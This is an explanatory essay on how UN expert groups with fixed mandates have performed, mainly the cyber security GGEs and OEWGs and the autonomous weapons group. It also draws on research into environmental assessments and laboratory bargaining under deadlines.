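# Do expert groups on fast-moving technology produce results under fixed mandates?

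## What are these expert groups, and what counts as a result?

Governments often give a technical subject to a group of experts under a fixed mandate, which consists of a written task, a list of members and a date by which the group must report and disband. Diplomats have used fixed mandates in arms control for decades, and similar arrangements cover climate change, the ozone layer, chemical and biological weapons and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Fixed mandates are poorly suited to fast-moving subjects, because the group has to answer a question written years earlier, and the subject has changed since.

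Cyber security shows how much can change while an expert group is at work. The UN General Assembly set up two groups on the subject in December 2018, and both finished in 2021 after the pandemic delayed them. *The United Nations' cyberstability processes* (2021) recounts that, in the meantime, state hackers broke into organisations through SolarWinds software and Microsoft Exchange, and a ransomware attack interrupted fuel supplies to parts of the United States. The diplomats were able to take some later events into account. In one of the two reports, they singled out health care as infrastructure that states should leave alone, in response to a pandemic that began after the Assembly wrote the mandate.

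### Who sits in these groups

The UN's usual small format is the group of governmental experts (GGE), which the Secretary-General appoints to study one subject and report to the General Assembly. NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*, which covers nine disarmament subjects given to GGEs, lists groups of 10 to 25 members that very often met for three sessions of a week or two each. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, a GGE on preventing an arms race in outer space had two two-week sessions, one in 2023 and one in 2024, in which it had to recommend the main elements of a legally binding treaty.

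It is less clear whom these experts speak for. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will describes the 25 members of the 2019–2021 cyber GGE as working in a personal capacity, but UNODA lists them by country. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), writing as UNODA officials, say in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that GGEs formally advise the Secretary-General but have increasingly worked as negotiating forums between governments. Their description fits the groups' behaviour better, so a GGE member is best thought of as a diplomat with a technical brief.

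The GGE on autonomous weapons is an exception to the size rule. It admits every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty it works under, and UNODA notes that other states, civil society and academics may also attend.

An open-ended working group, or OEWG, admits all UN member states. "Open-ended" refers to the group's membership, not how long it lasts. The second cyber OEWG, for example, had a five-year mandate that ran from 2021 to 2025. A permanent forum replaced it. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes this forum as having a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years.

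Members of scientific panels, by contrast, do serve in a personal capacity. The newest such panel is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, no more than two may share a nationality, and all must disclose financial and personal interests. The panel is a standing body that must report every year. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel contrasts it with the Secretary-General's earlier advisory body on AI, a temporary group that started in 2023 and stopped after delivering one report in 2024.

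The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a hybrid in which scientists write the reports and governments then approve the summaries line by line. The ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons treaties have each had their own expert panels.

### Three design choices and a decision rule

Whoever creates such a group decides how long it lasts, how many members it has, whether they answer to governments, and what form its output takes. A group may recommend rules for states to follow, or it may write an assessment, a report that judges the state of existing research for decision-makers. Under its mandate, the AI panel may only write assessments. It may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI.

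UN security bodies nearly always decide by consensus, which requires only that no member formally objects. A state can therefore let a text through and still criticize it afterwards. In July 2025 the United States did this with the final report of the cyber OEWG, dissociating itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the UN's development goals. Any member can also block a text. Ebo and Prizeman record that a single expert's objection has sometimes prevented a GGE from agreeing on a substantive report. They add that in the Conference on Disarmament, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. A failure that looks like one country's doing may therefore have had several quiet supporters.

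No one outside the AI panel has such a veto, because its findings do not go to the UN for review or approval.

### Four tests of a result

People who call one of these groups a success can mean quite different things, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. The group delivered. It adopted a substantive report by its date; a note recording that meetings took place does not count.
2. The report said something new, meaning something that states had not already agreed or that was not already common knowledge. An assessment does no new research, but a fresh judgement of how strong the evidence is would pass.
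3. Others took it up, in a later resolution, treaty, law, budget or official position.
4. Conduct changed. States, companies or armies did something differently.

A series of GGEs has reviewed the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a scheme under which governments report their arms transfers each year. These reviews show that a group can deliver a report without saying much new. According to NTI, the 2003 group recommended widening the Register's scope by lowering the reporting threshold for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and adding portable anti-aircraft missiles. The 2009 group also met three times and delivered a report, but it could not agree to add a category for either small arms or armed drones. It asked that future groups get enough time to finish their programme.

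The gap between what a group delivers and how states behave can be even wider. In 2015 a cyber GGE agreed 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour, which the General Assembly endorsed. One asks states not to let anyone use their territory for malicious cyber activity. Six years later, *The United Nations’ cyberstability processes* found that some governments were still tolerating ransomware gangs inside their borders, and attributed this to the lack of consequences. The group had delivered, said something new and seen others take it up, but at least on this norm, a change in conduct is hard to find.

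### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The most widely used explanation of why governments act on some reports and not others comes from research on the environment. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argued that information influences decisions only when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. The same line of work reached a wider audience with *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

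Relevance, also called salience, means that the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives while that choice is still open. Credibility means that the user finds the information technically sound. Most users cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, which organisation backed the work, and whether interests seemed to decide the outcome. Legitimacy means that the user thinks the process was fair and took their concerns into account. All three depend on the user's perception, so readers in New Delhi can distrust a report that readers in Washington find credible.

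A serious shortfall in any one of them is enough to make the work fail. Cash and colleagues use the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example of a shortfall in relevance. The scientists finished it, but the parties to the biodiversity treaty, its main intended audience, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy. Its founders took great care over peer review and vetting participants, but participants from developing countries then began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

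Relevance, credibility and fairness can work against one another. If decision-makers help to set the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped them. Isolating the scientists protects credibility but makes them more likely to answer questions that decision-makers did not ask. Adding members to make the process fairer can change the subject so much that one of the audiences loses interest. Some changes can improve all three at once, such as bringing developing-country scientists into an assessment run by rich countries. It can also help to involve stakeholders and experts at different stages. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups of stakeholders, who helped to scope the questions, and then handed over to experts. Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for balancing the three.

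The framework applies fairly easily to the UN groups. A GGE of 25 states can write text that its own members will find relevant, but the other 168 UN members had no seat. When the first cyber OEWG endorsed the older GGE norms in 2021, it added little of substance but made the norms more legitimate. *The United Nations’ cyberstability processes* counts this as an achievement because every state had the chance to challenge the norms and none reopened them. A report on a fast-moving technology can also lose its relevance by coming out late, however good its science.

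The framework's original case studies cover groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. None involves a security negotiation or a technology that changes from month to month, so the framework may be less reliable in those settings. The El Niño comparison is the most persuasive. In the Pacific, a centre founded in 1994 passed questions and data between climate modellers and island water managers, and the managers came to see its forecasts as relevant, credible and fair. Southern Africa had no equivalent, and many farmers there got forecasts late or could not interpret them. But some of those farmers may also have lacked the means to act on any forecast, a problem unrelated to the lack of such a centre. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, since it is easy to assume that a report nobody used must have lacked relevance.

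*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has since applied a version of the framework to health, with "quality" in place of credibility. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues link the three judgements to rules about who participates, how the group frames its subject and what it covers. The people drafting a mandate can control those rules.

### What the environmental record adds

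The largest comparison of this kind is a 2006 book edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson. In its opening chapter, "Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments", Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) write that the research team first studied the content of reports but soon decided that this was the wrong place to look for influence. In almost every case, the influence seemed to come from the process around the report, in which scientists, officials and others argued, learned and got used to each other.

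This is a fair objection to the four tests. The first two are about documents. The third and fourth measure a process's effects only when they appear in a resolution or in behaviour, so a group that trained a hundred diplomats in an unfamiliar subject and then failed to agree would score zero. The tests are still worth having because other people can check them, but they will undercount results, especially for large groups, where teaching the participants is much of the purpose.

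The book advises practitioners to develop influence over time, which is hard for a group that disbands after one report. It also found some signs that assessors get better with practice, but lists this among its more speculative conclusions, which rest on one or two cases. Influence also varied a great deal by audience. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less effect in India than in developed countries.

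### Why cause is hard to show

Clark and colleagues say they offer propositions rather than test hypotheses, and their cases show why. One chapter attributes the different responses of Polish and Bulgarian actors to how the assessments were run, which suggests that design matters. Another finds that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the politics around them had changed, and that the assessments themselves mattered less. If both chapters are right, political conditions can make a well-designed group fail or a poorly designed one succeed.

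The UN groups raise the same problem with even fewer cases. Six GGEs worked on cyber security between 2004 and 2021. Digital Watch's *UN Group of Governmental Experts* lists four consensus reports from them and records that the group that met in 2016 and 2017 broke up without one. The groups' size and task changed from one to the next, as did relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

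States decide which subjects get a group and how narrow its task is, so a group may succeed because its task was easy. The GGE on tracing illicit small arms agreed at its first meeting to report only on whether an instrument was feasible, not to negotiate one. It finished in June 2003 with agreed recommendations, including that states should negotiate one. This selection can also make the format look worse than it is, because some of the hardest subjects end up with small expert groups. Ebo and Prizeman say that GGEs took on their negotiating role partly because other disarmament bodies had stalled, and the Conference on Disarmament has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

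Nobody can observe what would have happened if an expert group had never met. Attacks on hospitals and pipelines might have been more common without the 2015 norms. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the pair of cyber groups that reported in 2021, one with 25 members and one open to all, which worked on the same subject in the same years. The comparison is imperfect because the two chairs coordinated closely and the smaller group finished a few weeks after the larger one, when the larger group's report was already available.

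## What did the UN cyber groups produce?

Russia first asked the United Nations to take up cyber security in 1998. UN documents use the term "ICT security", where ICT stands for information and communications technologies. Between 2004 and 2025 the General Assembly gave the subject to six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) and two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs). All eight had to decide by consensus, and six of them adopted a substantive report.

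| Group | Members | Formal sessions | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE 2004–2005 | 15 states | 4 weeks | No report | Nothing |
| GGE 2009–2010 | 15 states | 3 weeks and 3 days | Report | A list of topics for further talks |
| GGE 2012–2013 | 15 states | 3 weeks | Report | International law applies to cyberspace |
| GGE 2014–2015 | 20 states | 4 weeks | Report | Eleven voluntary norms |
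| GGE 2016–2017 | 25 states | 4 weeks | No report | Nothing |
| OEWG 2019–2021 | All UN members | 3 weeks | Report and a separate chair's summary | Backing from all states for earlier results |
| GGE 2019–2021 | 25 states | 4 weeks, half of it online | Report | Commentary on the norms; humanitarian law named |
| OEWG 2021–2025 | All UN members | 11 weeks | Three progress reports and a final report | A directory of contacts; a permanent forum |

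Meeting time does little to explain which groups succeeded. The GGE that finished in 2013 reached what was probably the most important agreement in the series with only three weeks of formal sessions, while both GGEs that failed had four weeks.

### The first four GGEs

The Assembly's first mandate, from December 2003, was vague. It covered threats to information security, possible joint measures against them, and a study of "relevant international concepts". Fifteen states sent experts, who elected Andrey Krutskikh of Russia as chair, but after a year they had produced no results. The United Nations' official record, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005), attributes this to "the complexity of the issues involved". UNODA gives a more specific reason, that the members disagreed over whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure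 that carries it. Governments that regard hostile propaganda as a security threat will want to discuss content, against the wishes of those that worry about censorship.

The next group met in 2009 and 2010. It also had 15 members, Krutskikh chaired it again, and Michele Markoff was again the American expert. This time they agreed. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2010) has three pages of substance and five recommendations, nearly all of them for more discussion of norms, confidence-building, national laws, help for poorer countries and common definitions. Little of it would have been new to a newspaper reader. Still, American, Russian and Chinese experts had endorsed a shared description of the problem, including the point that uncertainty about who is behind an attack can lead states to misread one another.

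The 2013 group went much further. Its mandate covered threats, norms of state behaviour and confidence-building, but did not mention international law. Yet its main finding, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2013), was that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. The Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states, so a government that accepted this finding could no longer argue that the ban does not apply online. The experts added that a state's sovereignty covers the computer infrastructure on its territory, and that states must not use proxies, such as criminal hackers, to commit wrongful acts.

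According to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Takes a Big Step Forward on Cybersecurity*, no group of governmental experts had reached such an agreement at UN level before. All five permanent members of the Security Council were part of the agreement. The Assembly then added the follow-up question of how international law applies to the next group's mandate.

### The eleven norms of 2015

That next group had 20 members and met for four separate weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. Its main product was a list of 11 norms, which the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) describes as voluntary and non-binding. Under eight of them, states should:

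- cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure;
- consider all the relevant information when an incident occurs, including how hard it is to identify the attacker;
- help one another to prosecute terrorist and criminal uses;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help;
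- take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products secure;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

The remaining three are prohibitions, the ones that would constrain an intelligence service or an army. One of them, which bars states from letting others use their territory for wrongful acts, has already come up in connection with ransomware gangs.

Another norm concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. The norm covers only operations "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can say that the norm does not apply. It also appears to leave out spying, since an intruder who breaks into an electricity company's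 network and waits there has not yet damaged or impaired anything.

The last prohibition protects computer emergency response teams, the technical staff who coordinate a country's response to cyber incidents. States should not attack another country's team or use their own for attacks. These teams have to exchange technical details across borders during a crisis, and they can do so only if each believes the other is really there to respond to incidents.

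*The 2015 GGE Report*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, judged that the sections of the group's report on threats, confidence-building and help for poorer countries came largely from the 2013 text. It counted the norms on critical infrastructure and emergency teams as the real additions, and credited the United States with getting them adopted.

The 2015 experts agreed on international law partly by leaving words out. They listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction but did not name their source, international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. They also noted that states have an "inherent right" to take measures recognized in the UN Charter. That phrase comes from Article 51, which allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack. The Cipher Brief, a US security news site, reports that American negotiators wanted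 an explicit reference to Article 51 and that other states blocked any mention of self-defence.

### The failure of 2017

The next GGE had 25 members, a similar mandate and another four weeks of sessions. Its experts worked through several drafts, the last on the final day, but reached no consensus, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017). The Cipher Brief recounts that the chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, then kept the group open and circulated a revised text in July, without success. The European Society of International Law's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the breakdown to paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with three legal questions that the earlier groups had avoided or blurred.

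One disagreement was over how international law applies in wartime. Supporters of the draft wanted to name international humanitarian law, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians. Russia, China, Cuba and several others objected. Cuba argued that naming it "would legitimize a scenario of war". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, has argued that it limits what armies may do once a war has started, and that applying it to cyber operations does not make starting a war any more acceptable.

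The group's members also could not agree that self-defence applied to cyberspace. Naming it would have confirmed that a sufficiently serious cyber attack can justify a military response, possibly with conventional weapons. Because of this disagreement, the group never got to the practical problem of deciding how serious an attack must be. *The UN GGE is dead*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that one possible threshold would exclude some of the best-known incidents, including the 2007 attack that flooded Estonian websites with traffic.

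The remaining dispute was over countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. For instance, a country under attack from a foreign government's servers might break into those servers to shut them down. The draft referred to countermeasures as a right to respond to internationally wrongful acts.

Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) offers one explanation for the failure. It argues that the objections must have been political, because no international lawyer could by then deny that all three bodies of law applied. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the objections came two years after Russia and China had accepted the principles of humanitarian law and the "inherent right".

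The Cipher Brief points to relations between the great powers, which had been better when the earlier groups met. Bad relations must have made consensus harder, but they did not rule it out. The 2015 group held all its sessions after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and still agreed. The 2021 group agreed within months of the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion, which Washington blamed on Russian intelligence.

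A third explanation is the format. EUISS, the European Union's security think tank, attributed the deadlock to expanding membership, format and timing. The growth in membership cannot have been decisive, since a group of 15 had failed in 2005 and a group of 25 would succeed in 2021. The consensus rule applied to all eight groups, so by itself it cannot explain why two of them failed. It does explain why the 2017 deadlock over the legal section also meant losing the drafts' work on threats, norms, confidence-building and help for poorer countries. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Turning down the heat on cyber norms?* points out that a GGE can produce a consensus report or none at all, so outsiders never see partial progress.

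The most convincing explanation is that the subject had become harder. The 2013 group could agree that international law applies, because it did not have to say how. The 2015 group could still agree because it only hinted at how. By 2017 the next step was to spell out the consequences, which favour some countries over others. A right to hit back is most useful to a state that can identify its attacker and retaliate. A country like Cuba may see it more as a licence for other states to retaliate. Agreement returned in 2021 once the experts stopped pressing two of the three points, which supports this explanation. But two failures are very little evidence, and more than one explanation could be true.

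### Two groups on the same subject

Reaching Critical Will reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee ended its 2017 session without any plan for continuing the cyber talks. Marconi and Greco (2025), in *Regulating Cyberspace*, describe how the United States proposed a sixth GGE a year later, while Russia proposed an OEWG. Russia presented its group as an alternative to "club agreements" among a few powerful countries. The United States, the European Union and others feared that talks in the new group would put state sovereignty above everything else, and wanted to protect what the GGEs had already achieved. The Assembly adopted both proposals.

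The OEWG finished first, in March 2021. It avoided a repeat of 2017 by splitting its output into a report that every state accepted and a summary of what they could not agree on, which the chair issued on his own authority. As a result, the agreed report was thin. It confirmed that international law applies and that states must settle disputes peacefully, and encouraged them to exchange views on the rest. It left humanitarian law to the chair's summary, despite support from many states and a plea from the Red Cross.

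Two months later, the GGE managed to include international humanitarian law. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) notes that this law applies only in situations of armed conflict and adds that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The disclaimer addresses Cuba's objection in almost the same words. Cuba was not a member of the group, but Russia and China were, and both accepted the text.

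Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) calls this the report's one major step forward in law. The report still did not use the term "self-defence" or explicitly mention countermeasures. The experts also left open whether sovereignty is a binding rule that a cyber operation can violate or, as the British government holds, only a general principle. If it is a rule, much of what states do to each other's networks may be illegal even when it falls far short of an armed attack.

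Most of the new material was commentary on the 11 norms. For the norm about a state's own territory, the experts said that a victim should notify the state from which an attack seems to come. That state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean that it accepts the accusation, and then take reasonable steps to end the activity. It does not have to monitor everything on its networks, and if it lacks the means to act, it can ask other states or private companies for help. The experts adopted this text three weeks after the ransomware attack on American fuel supplies, to which it clearly applied.

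Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, described the additions to the norms as "rather thin and even threadbare" in *Incremental Progress or Circular Motion?* (2021). He complained that the experts documented a steep rise in malicious activity, then answered it with the norms of six years earlier and some tentative suggestions. On software vulnerabilities, for example, they wrote that states "could consider" putting legal frameworks in place. He also pointed out that most state hacking happens outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply. That is a strong reason not to make too much of the legal breakthrough. But he undersells the commentary, which makes it much harder for a government to claim credibly, as it could before 2021, that it does not know what the territory norm requires of it.

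### Five years of the second OEWG

The Assembly gave the second OEWG a mandate to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building, help for poorer countries and the form of future talks. Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired its 11 week-long sessions between December 2021 and July 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counted 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers. The group agreed on annual progress reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and produced a final report in July 2025.

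These annual reports gave it a way to respond to events, which a GGE with a single deadline largely lacks. ChatGPT appeared a year after the first session, and states later discussed the spread of large language models and advances in quantum computing under the section on threats. Discussions also became more practical. Delegates took part in incident simulations and discussed specific proposals, such as a voluntary checklist for implementing the norms.

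The most concrete result was a global directory of points of contact. Each participating government names diplomats and technical staff whom others can reach in an emergency, so an official who sees an attack coming from another country knows whom to call. The 2013 GGE had suggested that states exchange information about national contacts, and the 2015 GGE had recommended a directory. States agreed to set up the global version in 2022 and settled how it would work a year later. Ten years was a long time to set up a contact list, but the list is more useful with every UN member invited to join than it would have been with 20.

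The group made little progress on norms and law. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026), the last chapter of the UNIDIR study, identifies a recurring argument over whether to develop new rules or implement existing ones. Russia and China had already circulated a draft code of conduct in 2011, while the United States and its partners preferred existing law supplemented by voluntary norms. The chapter also cites the worsening security situation and the caution of states worried about their sovereignty as obstacles. States postponed these questions to the permanent Global Mechanism, which *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, calls the final report's main recommendation.

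Dominioni and Persi Paoli give Gafoor much of the credit for the group's repeated agreement. He moved in small steps and sent delegations a list of questions before each session, so they arrived ready to discuss the same topics. The chapter also credits delegates who quietly looked for compromises and the UN bodies that supplied background papers and training. UNIDIR was one of those bodies, so on this last point it is judging its own work.

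### Scoring the groups on the four tests

The groups have a good record of producing reports on time. Four of the six GGEs and both OEWGs adopted a report by their deadline, although the pandemic had pushed the first OEWG's deadline from 2020 to 2021.

Nearly everything new and substantive that the groups produced dates from 2013 and 2015. No later group has added a norm to the 11, though later groups explained the norms, won wider support for them and built the directory. Marconi and Greco likewise find that the OEWGs largely repeated earlier GGE reports. Whether this counts as stagnation depends on what one thinks was missing. If states already had adequate rules but were not following them, explaining the rules and training officials was sensible. The case for new rules is stronger where the norms have obvious gaps, as with intruders who enter a power company's network and wait.

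Formal uptake of the groups' reports is strong. A joint proposal published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT (2020), lists the General Assembly's endorsements of the 2010, 2013 and 2015 reports, all by consensus. The Assembly merely invited states to take the 2010 recommendations into account when sending their views to the Secretary-General, but after the 2015 report it called on them to be guided by that report in their use of ICTs, which is about as far as it can go with a voluntary text.

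Fewer governments have worked out what the agreed principles mean for them. Khotcholava reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (UNIDIR, October 2026) that 37 states have a published position on international law in cyberspace. That is 19 per cent of the UN's 193 members, 13 years after a GGE first agreed that international law applies. The figure understates interest, since many foreign ministries lack the lawyers to draft such a position. The 2021 GGE did help, because its mandate asked for an annex of its members' national views. But a treaty or a settled custom would need many more states to say what they think the law is.

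Evidence on how states apply the norms at home is weaker still. DFAT published a proposal for a survey in which governments would report on their own implementation. The first OEWG recommended the survey, and the 2021 GGE encouraged states to use it. Because participation is voluntary and the answers are self-reported, they are more likely to show which countries have a cyber strategy than which ones restrain their hackers. According to Marconi and Greco, no mechanism exists to hold states accountable for breaking the norms.

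The record is worst on states' conduct. In December 2015, six months after the experts finished the norms, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Moscow denies carrying out. Russia had belonged to the GGE that wrote the norm on critical infrastructure. In February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off internet users there and in several other European countries. The experts' 2021 United Nations report finds that malicious incidents involving states and others had "increased in scope, scale, severity and sophistication".

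The SolarWinds hackers seem to have been after information, and none of the 11 norms forbids espionage. But they also planted hidden code in a supplier's software, which is hard to reconcile with the norm on supply chains.

Defenders of the norms reply that a rule can be useful even when states break it, because it gives the victim and its allies grounds for protest. The 2015 United Nations report made the same argument, saying that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". Governments have used them this way. In May 2022, when the European Union blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, it described the attack as contrary to expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. Without the norms, the EU could only have called the attack harmful or argued points of law on which states still disagree.

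The reply has some merit, but protest has so far had very few consequences for the accused. Some members of the 2021 group also seem to have disliked the idea of states judging one another. The matching paragraph in their report repeats that norms reflect expectations and set standards, but leaves out the clause about assessing what states do and intend. The clearest change in behaviour traceable to these groups is modest. Governments have named contacts for the directory, and UN bodies have run an exercise to practise using it.

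### Was cyber unusual?

Four of the six cyber groups agreed reports, which is a typical rate. Since 2000 the General Assembly has also created three GGEs on missiles and three on security in outer space, and four of those six agreed reports too. The missile groups agreed reports in 2002 and 2008 and failed in 2004. The space groups agreed reports in 2013 and 2024 and failed in 2019.

The space reports also resemble the cyber ones in content. The 2013 group, which had 15 members, recommended voluntary measures such as exchanging information about space policies and giving notice of launches. The 25-member group that failed in 2019 had the more ambitious task of considering elements of a binding treaty against an arms race in space. A few weeks later, another group of 25 agreed on a report about the narrower and more technical question of verifying nuclear disarmament (UN Geneva, *Group of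 Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification*, 2019). This fits the idea that the difficulty of the subject matters more than the size of the group, but does not prove it, because the 2024 space group also had a treaty on its agenda and reached agreement.

Open-ended working groups have done less well outside cyber. One on reducing threats in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, so the two cyber successes are weak evidence of what open membership achieves in general. The quality of the chair does not explain which groups of governmental experts succeeded, since Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chaired both the space group that failed in 2019 and the cyber group that succeeded in 2021.

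## Does an expiring mandate make a group agree?

All eight UN cyber groups had an end date, and two of them still ended without agreement. An end date does not guarantee agreement, but it might make it more likely. The usual argument is that delegations hold back concessions for as long as they can, because the other side might settle for less later. Without an end date, they could keep waiting indefinitely.

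End dates can also hinder a group, because its members have to decide what will replace it, and that can use up time and goodwill they might have spent on the subject. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, a 2026 essay from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct, describes both effects in the second cyber OEWG. It says that the pressure of expiring sessions produced the group's agreed texts, but that the question of a successor repeatedly distracted delegates from the substance.

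### Deadlines in the laboratory

Economists use the term "deadline effect" for the late rush to agree. The best-known demonstration is *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988), which reported on four experiments. Pairs of players had a fixed number of minutes to agree on how to share a prize, and got nothing if time ran out. Agreements clustered in the final seconds.

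Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, observe that changing the rules of such experiments affects this bunching much less than it affects the terms of the agreements. The bunching also occurs outside the laboratory. In a sample of civil lawsuits they cite, 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

In their own experiment, a time limit helped the player making the offers. That player offered another a share of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the other player refused, the first had to offer more or walk away, which left both with nothing. The 96 participants, most of them students in Boston, played 25 rounds each. Some had no time limit, some had three minutes per round and some had one minute. In rounds that ended in agreement, the player receiving the offers got an average of 13.3 tokens without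 a limit, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute. With a limit, the player making the offers could wait until the last moment and then leave the other a choice between a poor deal and nothing. Theory predicted a much larger effect, with the player making the offers keeping 24 of the 25 tokens.

The time limit also made failure to agree more common. By the paper's counts of agreements, 13 per cent of rounds ended without a deal when there was no limit, compared with 20 per cent under a three-minute limit and 22 per cent under a one-minute limit. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, by Karagözoğlu and Kocher, also found more disagreements under greater time pressure, especially among pairs whose opening proposals conflicted most.

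The lateness of agreements in the laboratory probably carries over to states. Whether the other findings do depends on what each side loses if time runs out. In the laboratory both players lose everything, and a lawsuit that does not settle goes to court, which is a risk for both parties. When a UN group runs out of time, existing law stays as it is, so the deadline puts pressure only on the states that want a change. States can also give themselves more time, which the players could not do. A diplomat in Geneva may also need permission from a ministry that is closed for the night, whereas two students dividing $1.25 can decide for themselves.

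### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of renewals

States have kept renewing the mandate of the group on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without intervention by a human operator. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The parties restrict particular weapons through separate protocols and decide everything by consensus.

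Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. A review conference in 2016 created the GGE, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were a modest result for five years of meetings, since hardly any government had argued against them.

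States kept the group going with slightly different instructions. From December 2021, its task was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 the parties made the task more specific, requiring the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' briefing on the mandate, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". It let supporters of a treaty start drafting its contents while opponents could say that they were drafting something else.

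The mandate required the group to report to the next review conference, in November 2026, but also set an earlier target. According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), a briefing from a British campaign group, states wanted the work finished "preferably by the end of 2025".

The preferred date had little effect. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries, saying that the draft text already fulfilled the mandate and that they were ready to negotiate on it. Other members were not ready. The parties' annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and scheduled two more sessions for 2026. In December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still had square brackets around disputed words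 and carried a warning that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

Missing the earlier date had no consequences for anyone, which makes it a useful comparison for what happened when the mandate itself was about to expire. By then the work had more support. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the draft in August 2026. The end date may have helped by forcing governments to say what they wanted to happen next. But the draft had also improved in the meantime, and armies had gone on using more autonomous weapons.

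### The last week of the mandate

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had organised its work around a single "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he said the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Before the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed a draft that captured much of the substance of those discussions (ICRC, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

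The group then cut much of the draft in five days. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version does not mention ethics or the design and development of the weapons. It refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law, including human rights law.

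References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Brazil complained that several of these had been in every earlier version. These properties matter to the law because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether using it would be lawful. Without traceability, nobody can work out afterwards why it hit a civilian vehicle.

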